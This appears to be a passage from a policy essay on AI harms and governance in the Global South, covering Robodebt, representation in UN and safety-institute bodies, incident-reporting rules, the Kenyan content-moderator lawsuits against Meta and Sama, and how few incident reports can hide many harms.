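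Withdrawing the service would prevent 0.1 expected deaths abroad but lead to 20 more deaths a year in the country, because the service saves 20 more people than it kills. Withdrawal looks prudent if the company counts only the deaths abroad. It would be better to keep the service and reduce the 40 deaths it causes, for instance by paying nurses to review urgent answers. If the attack could kill a million people, the expected deaths abroad would rise to 100 and withdrawal might be right, provided that the attacker couldn't use another model.

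The evidence needed also changes. An assessor worried about attacks abroad will ask about border controls, criminal networks and stolen accounts. To estimate the 40 deaths, she needs clinic records and someone who can interview patients. In the weakest states this evidence is the hardest to get, so the estimate for people inside the country will be much less certain than its importance requires. The developer could enter a range for the uncounted deaths instead of zero.

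A strong government can also cause the harm. Rotberg describes a kind of weak state that controls its territory and crushes dissent but gives its people very little, and he names North Korea, which has let people starve. Such a government might look like a reliable buyer of AI because it can guard a data centre and keep criminals out. If it then used face recognition to find its critics, it would tighten its control over its territory and make those critics less safe. An export official concerned only with theft could approve the sale without considering them.

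Governments with free elections and independent courts can do serious harm too. From 2015 Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The scheme, which had little to do with AI, spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. The government would then tell her that she owed it money.

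Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Claimants complained and journalists reported on it, but the government didn't abandon its method of calculating debts until November 2019, after a woman challenged her debt in court. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. Australia is among the least fragile countries on the usual indices, so an assessor who used them to decide where automated systems might hurt people would have had little reason to look there.

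## Who sets the safety agenda and who can seek redress

The woman who challenged her Robodebt bill in court had little reason to fear retaliation from the Australian government. Many people harmed by AI can't complain as safely, and they may also have no one to represent them when governments and companies decide which dangers to study.

### The silent security dilemma

In 2000 the scholar Lene Hansen described a *silent security dilemma*, in which people can't speak about a threat without making it worse. Her main case was honour killing in Pakistan. A woman who told the police that her relatives might kill her could provoke the attack. A woman who reported a rape and couldn't prove it also risked prosecution then for sex outside marriage. Hansen was criticising securitisation theory, which studies how people speak about threats and so has nothing to analyse when a woman stays silent for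 her own safety.

AI can create the same dilemma. Chenai Chair, who directs a research hub on African languages, warned at an event covered by Digital Watch that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women where inequality is high. Suppose a husband hears a man's voice on his wife's phone, becomes jealous and beats her. If he checks her messages, she can't safely complain to the developer, who will see only that a customer stopped using the service.

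Sarah Bertrand developed the criticism in her 2018 article "Can the subaltern securitize?" *Subaltern* is a term from postcolonial theory for people whom social hierarchies shut out of public debate. Bertrand argued that some of them can't speak, while others speak but are ignored by people with power or are misunderstood. She also warned that scholars and activists who speak on their behalf can end up replacing them.

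A seat at a meeting therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. Even a delegate whom others listen to may have no evidence to offer if nobody in her country can test the system she is worried about. Evidence can also come from people without a seat, such as the researchers who tested Google Translate in Tigrinya.

### Who has a seat

In 2025 the international network of safety institutes had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kenya was the only member without its own institute. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represents the country in the network. The seat has still been useful, because Kenyan officials took part in the network's 2025 tests, which included Swahili.

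According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The figure comes from a UN advisory body that examined seven non-UN initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, included many countries that had joined none of the seven earlier initiatives. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, though EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* puts the number above 170. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined any of the earlier initiatives. If all 163 countries in the lower count were UN members, at least 88 of them were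 among the 118 that UNCTAD found had joined none.

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which presented its report in Geneva, is also fairly balanced. The UN chose its members from over 2,600 applicants in more than 140 countries. According to the UN's *FAQ*, they are 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people of any nationality. Eight members are from African countries, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population, but at least four of the eight work at universities outside Africa. Mennatallah El-Assady, from Egypt, is at ETH Zurich, according to UN News, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, from Burkina Faso, is at the University of Luxembourg. Rita Orji, from Nigeria, and Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, teach in Canada and the United States. They may know their home countries very well, but they can't provide universities there with testing laboratories.

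The panel's mandate limits what it can do about missing evidence. It reviews existing research, does not cover military AI and makes no policy recommendations. If nobody has studied how a chatbot performs in Hausa, the panel can point out the gap, but running the tests is outside its mandate. It also had only about three months between its first meeting and its first report. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American vote doesn't stop the panel from working, but most of the companies whose unpublished test results it would like to see are American.

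### Who gets heard

The safety session in Geneva was about making national rules compatible, so delegates had little chance to discuss what safety should cover. Orembo reports that a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and that a South African delegate asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Both got to speak, but the choice of topic had already limited how the session could respond to their objections.

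The choice of El Salvador and Estonia to lead the dialogue was more encouraging. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets it as an attempt to shift influence away from the usual Western countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that several experts at a later discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence global AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The dialogue can't make rules, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

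An earlier meeting, the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, produced more specific results. It was the first of the main series of AI summits to take place in a developing country. Leading AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. Both commitments would help fill gaps in the evidence, but they are voluntary. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, told one session that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

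### Four ways to produce evidence

Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, argued for testing capacity at a UN discussion in New York. He said most states can't assess a frontier model and won't be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". KT Press, a Rwandan news outlet, reports that he described two rooms, one where AI companies discuss safety with each other and another where competing governments negotiate. Countries that build no frontier models are in neither room, though they will use the models and suffer when the models fail. He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing.

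"Ceremonial" is a little too strong, because a delegate without a laboratory can still vote, build a coalition or ask an awkward question. Kenya had no safety institute when it joined the network's tests. But Nsengiyumva is right that a government without testers has to rely on what a developer or another government tells it.

Segun and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, found that only 11 of the 41 African countries in a global index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, whether by the government or anyone else. The index used information from November 2021 to November 2023, so it misses more recent work, such as South Africa's 2024 policy framework. They propose a policy based on human rights, an African safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum.

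The early warning system would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation on social media, in messages and on the radio. It could help journalists respond to a false rumour before it leads to violence. A government could also use the system to find its critics, particularly if officials decide what counts as disinformation. Its builders would need to decide who controls it before switching it on.

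| Proposal | What it would do | Cost | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| African agenda for AI safety | Set up an institute, language tests, warnings and a forum that bargains with suppliers | No budget in the plan | Access to closed models; compensation for victims |
| Orembo's regional institute | Pool experts under the African Union and use evidence from civil society | No estimate | Power to make a developer fix a fault |
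| Rwanda's offer | Host shared testing at an existing national agency | No published figure | Independence from the host government |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Link research groups on three continents and develop tests and buying guidelines | No published figure | Legal powers; a guaranteed income |

A regional institute need not be expensive for each country. If the African Union's 55 members shared a budget one-tenth of the British institute's $65 million, they would pay an average of about $118,000 each a year. Getting enough computing power is harder. Segun and colleagues cite an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and they want the institute to secure access to advanced machines for testing frontier models. If a developer or a foreign government supplied the computers, it might gain influence over what the institute tests.

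The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which research groups launched at the New Delhi summit, avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't need governments to agree. Its first projects include tests in more languages, an assessment of health information systems and guidelines for public purchasing. Urvashi Aneja, whose Indian research group Digital Futures Lab helped found the network, considers purchasing an important way for countries in the Global South to influence the market. A health ministry can require a chatbot to pass a test in Swahili before buying it, without needing a new safety law. This requirement doesn't cover free chatbots that people choose for themselves, and a small ministry may not be a valuable enough customer to persuade a company to meet it.

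Several of these bodies could also duplicate each other's work. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the UN panel, said at the launch that networks were starting at the same time in Africa, China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Chair's hub is working on 50 of them. If two groups both started with Swahili, they would waste money that could have paid for a first test in Tigrinya.

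### When a government speaks for its people

All but the last of these proposals depend heavily on governments, which may not want what their people want. Before the Geneva dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

This doesn't prove that governments care less about harm, since a ministry without testers may reasonably see training them as the first step towards safety. Capacity-building also brings governments money and computers, so they have an interest in asking for it. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, called for finance and measurable progress. The other submissions came from groups that included companies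 and international organisations, so we can't infer from them what a market trader or a refugee would put first.

Surveillance is again the hardest case. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the police would use the cameras against the opposition. An opposition supporter can hardly ask her own government to raise that fear in Geneva. Rwanda's offer has a similar weakness. In 2021 Amnesty International reported that the Rwandan authorities had selected more than 3,500 phone numbers as possible targets for Pegasus spyware, which the government denied. A Rwandan state agency might be the wrong body to test surveillance software, even if it tested medical chatbots well. An African institute would be more credible on surveillance if its staff could publish findings without the host's permission.

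Civil society groups can make criticisms that governments won't. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Forum and the Global South Alliance told the Geneva dialogue that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy and lets powerful corporations escape responsibility. They asked governments to end the extraction of resources and labour for AI, deal with corporate impunity, share data fairly and pay for public computing power. They also want AI cooperation to follow a principle from climate treaties, under which all countries share the duty to act but those with more responsibility and money do more.

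Applied to AI, that principle could mean that the countries where frontier developers are based pay for testing elsewhere. Setting payments in proportion to responsibility would be harder than it is for climate change, because AI harm has no measure comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The headline demands also concern companies and relations between countries much more than governments that use AI against their own citizens. Bertrand's warning applies here too, since the groups speak for "communities in the South" that include employers and workers, officials and dissidents. But the statement raises one harm that hardly appears in the developers' frameworks, the treatment of people whose work trains AI models.

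### Who has to be told

People harmed by an AI system can't seek redress unless they find out what happened. Most rules on reporting AI incidents are meant to inform officials. The table compares these rules with Kenya's data protection law, which also requires notifying the person affected.

| Rule | Who must receive a report | Deadline | Notice to the person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, when the report goes to a suitable authority | Not required |
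| New York, RAISE Act as amended | A state office within the financial regulator | 72 hours | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The authority of the EU country where the incident happened | 15 days at most, with shorter limits for deaths and the gravest incidents | Not required |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Not required |
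| Kenya, Data Protection Act 2019 | The Data Commissioner | 72 hours | Required if a data breach creates a real risk of harm |

It can make sense to tell officials first, because a developer may not know who the victims are and an early public warning about a software flaw could help attackers. California also keeps the reports out of its public records system, though its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. None of this explains why nobody has to inform the victims later. Australia's government waited months to hear about the Medicare intrusion, and SB 53 gives foreign governments no right to be notified.

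SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, wherever they heard about it. But its specific protection for whistleblowers covers only employees of the developer whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, so it wouldn't cover someone in Nairobi who labels data for a contractor.

### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi in 2019 to check Facebook posts for Sama, an American outsourcing company. His work included watching a video of a beheading. Sama dismissed him that year after he tried to organise his colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging forced labour, poor psychological support and an attack on the workers' right to organise. The companies denied wrongdoing.

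A second group, which grew to about 185 moderators, sued in 2023. Sama was closing its moderation business, and Meta had moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. The moderators claimed that their dismissals were unlawful and that Majorel had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama. Many came from other African countries and needed a job to keep their right to live in Kenya. They had also signed confidentiality agreements. A moderator in that position who complained could lose both her income and her home, which is a milder form of Hansen's dilemma.

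Other Sama employees did similar work directly for AI safety. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label passages of text for OpenAI, some of which described child sexual abuse and torture. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that protected ChatGPT's users from seeing such material in its answers. Several of the workers said the labelling had left them with lasting psychological harm. In July 2023 four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate, separately from the lawsuits against Meta.

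Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that didn't employ the moderators. A judge in Nairobi rejected its attempt to leave Motaung's case in February 2023. In June, another judge made a preliminary finding in a second case that Meta was the moderators' main employer and Sama only its agent. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. By then, it had taken Motaung 28 months to establish that a court in the city where he had worked could hear his claim against Meta.

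American moderators had a shorter wait. They sued Facebook in September 2018, and in May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to a group of more than 11,000. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis would receive more. The American moderators also worked for contractors, but they could sue in Facebook's home state.

Each side holds part of the evidence. The moderators can describe what they saw and have doctors examine them. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports in which Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at a Nairobi hospital, had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. They were already part of a lawsuit, so the figure isn't a rate for all moderators, and a diagnosis alone doesn't prove what caused the illness. The companies hold the contracts between Meta and its suppliers, and the logs of what each person had to watch. Similarly,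 the woman in Lagos might still have the chatbot's answer on her phone, but only the developer could check whether the chatbot had given the same answer to thousands of others. The United Nations panel finds that too little transparency about AI systems makes it harder to hold developers and users legally accountable and to obtain an effective remedy.

By mid-2025, three years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether the moderators' treatment broke Kenyan law. Even if the moderators won, they might not be paid promptly. If Meta refused to pay and had too few assets in Kenya, they would have to ask a court elsewhere, probably in California, to enforce the judgment. California courts enforce foreign money judgments, but a defendant can object, for example by arguing that the foreign proceedings were unfair.

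The government of Kenya, the only African member of the safety network, has not always sided with the workers. In late 2024 its senators considered a bill that would make local outsourcing companies, not their foreign clients, answer for claims like these. President William Ruto supported protecting the industry, which employs many young Kenyans. His worry about jobs is reasonable, because a company that fears lawsuits can move the work to another country. But the bill would have made redress harder for future workers who help make AI safe, because they would have had a claim only against the contractor, which usually has less money and less control over the work.

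A related case concerns people who never worked for Meta. In November 2021 gunmen in Ethiopia killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, after Facebook posts attacked him and revealed where he lived. His son and other petitioners sued Meta in Kenya, alleging that its recommendation software had spread hateful posts during the war in Tigray. The case was connected to Kenya because moderators in Nairobi had handled Ethiopian content. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. If the moderators had worked in Dublin, the family might have been unable to sue in any African court outside Ethiopia.

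### Why few reports can hide many harms

Most people will never bring a lawsuit, so researchers also collect accounts of AI failures in public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit cases and editors check them. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. Both rely heavily on news reports, especially in English, and American cases are prominent. A country with many newspapers and lawyers will therefore appear to have more incidents than one where few reporters cover technology, even if the second has more victims.

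The categories used to record harms also matter. If police record a beating prompted by a voice on a phone at all, they will probably record it as domestic violence. The Global South network plans to list gender-related harms so that incident databases can record such cases consistently.

Even a well-established reporting system can miss most cases of harm. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that, in the median study, 94% of cases went unreported. If an AI system harmed 1,000 people in one country and 6% reported it, officials would receive 60 reports. If it harmed 3,000 in another country and 0.5% reported it, they would receive 15. A developer that used the number of reports to measure harm would send its engineers to the first country, even though the system had harmed three times as many people in the second.

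Pooling incident reports in a shared database would help, because a fault that looks like a single accident in each of ten countries may be a pattern across all ten. The UN panel has noted that no company or country is likely to see enough incidents to identify every pattern alone, according to KT Press. However, the database would include only the incidents that people report.

Researchers can estimate how many victims are unrecorded by comparing two separate lists. Suppose a clinic knows of 40 people whom a chatbot harmed and a women's group knows of 30, with six people on both lists. The clinic has found six of the group's 30 cases, or a fifth, so its 40 cases are probably about a fifth of the total. That suggests around 200 victims, although the lists name only 64. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Women who are afraid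 to speak will probably be on neither list, which would make the true number higher than 200.
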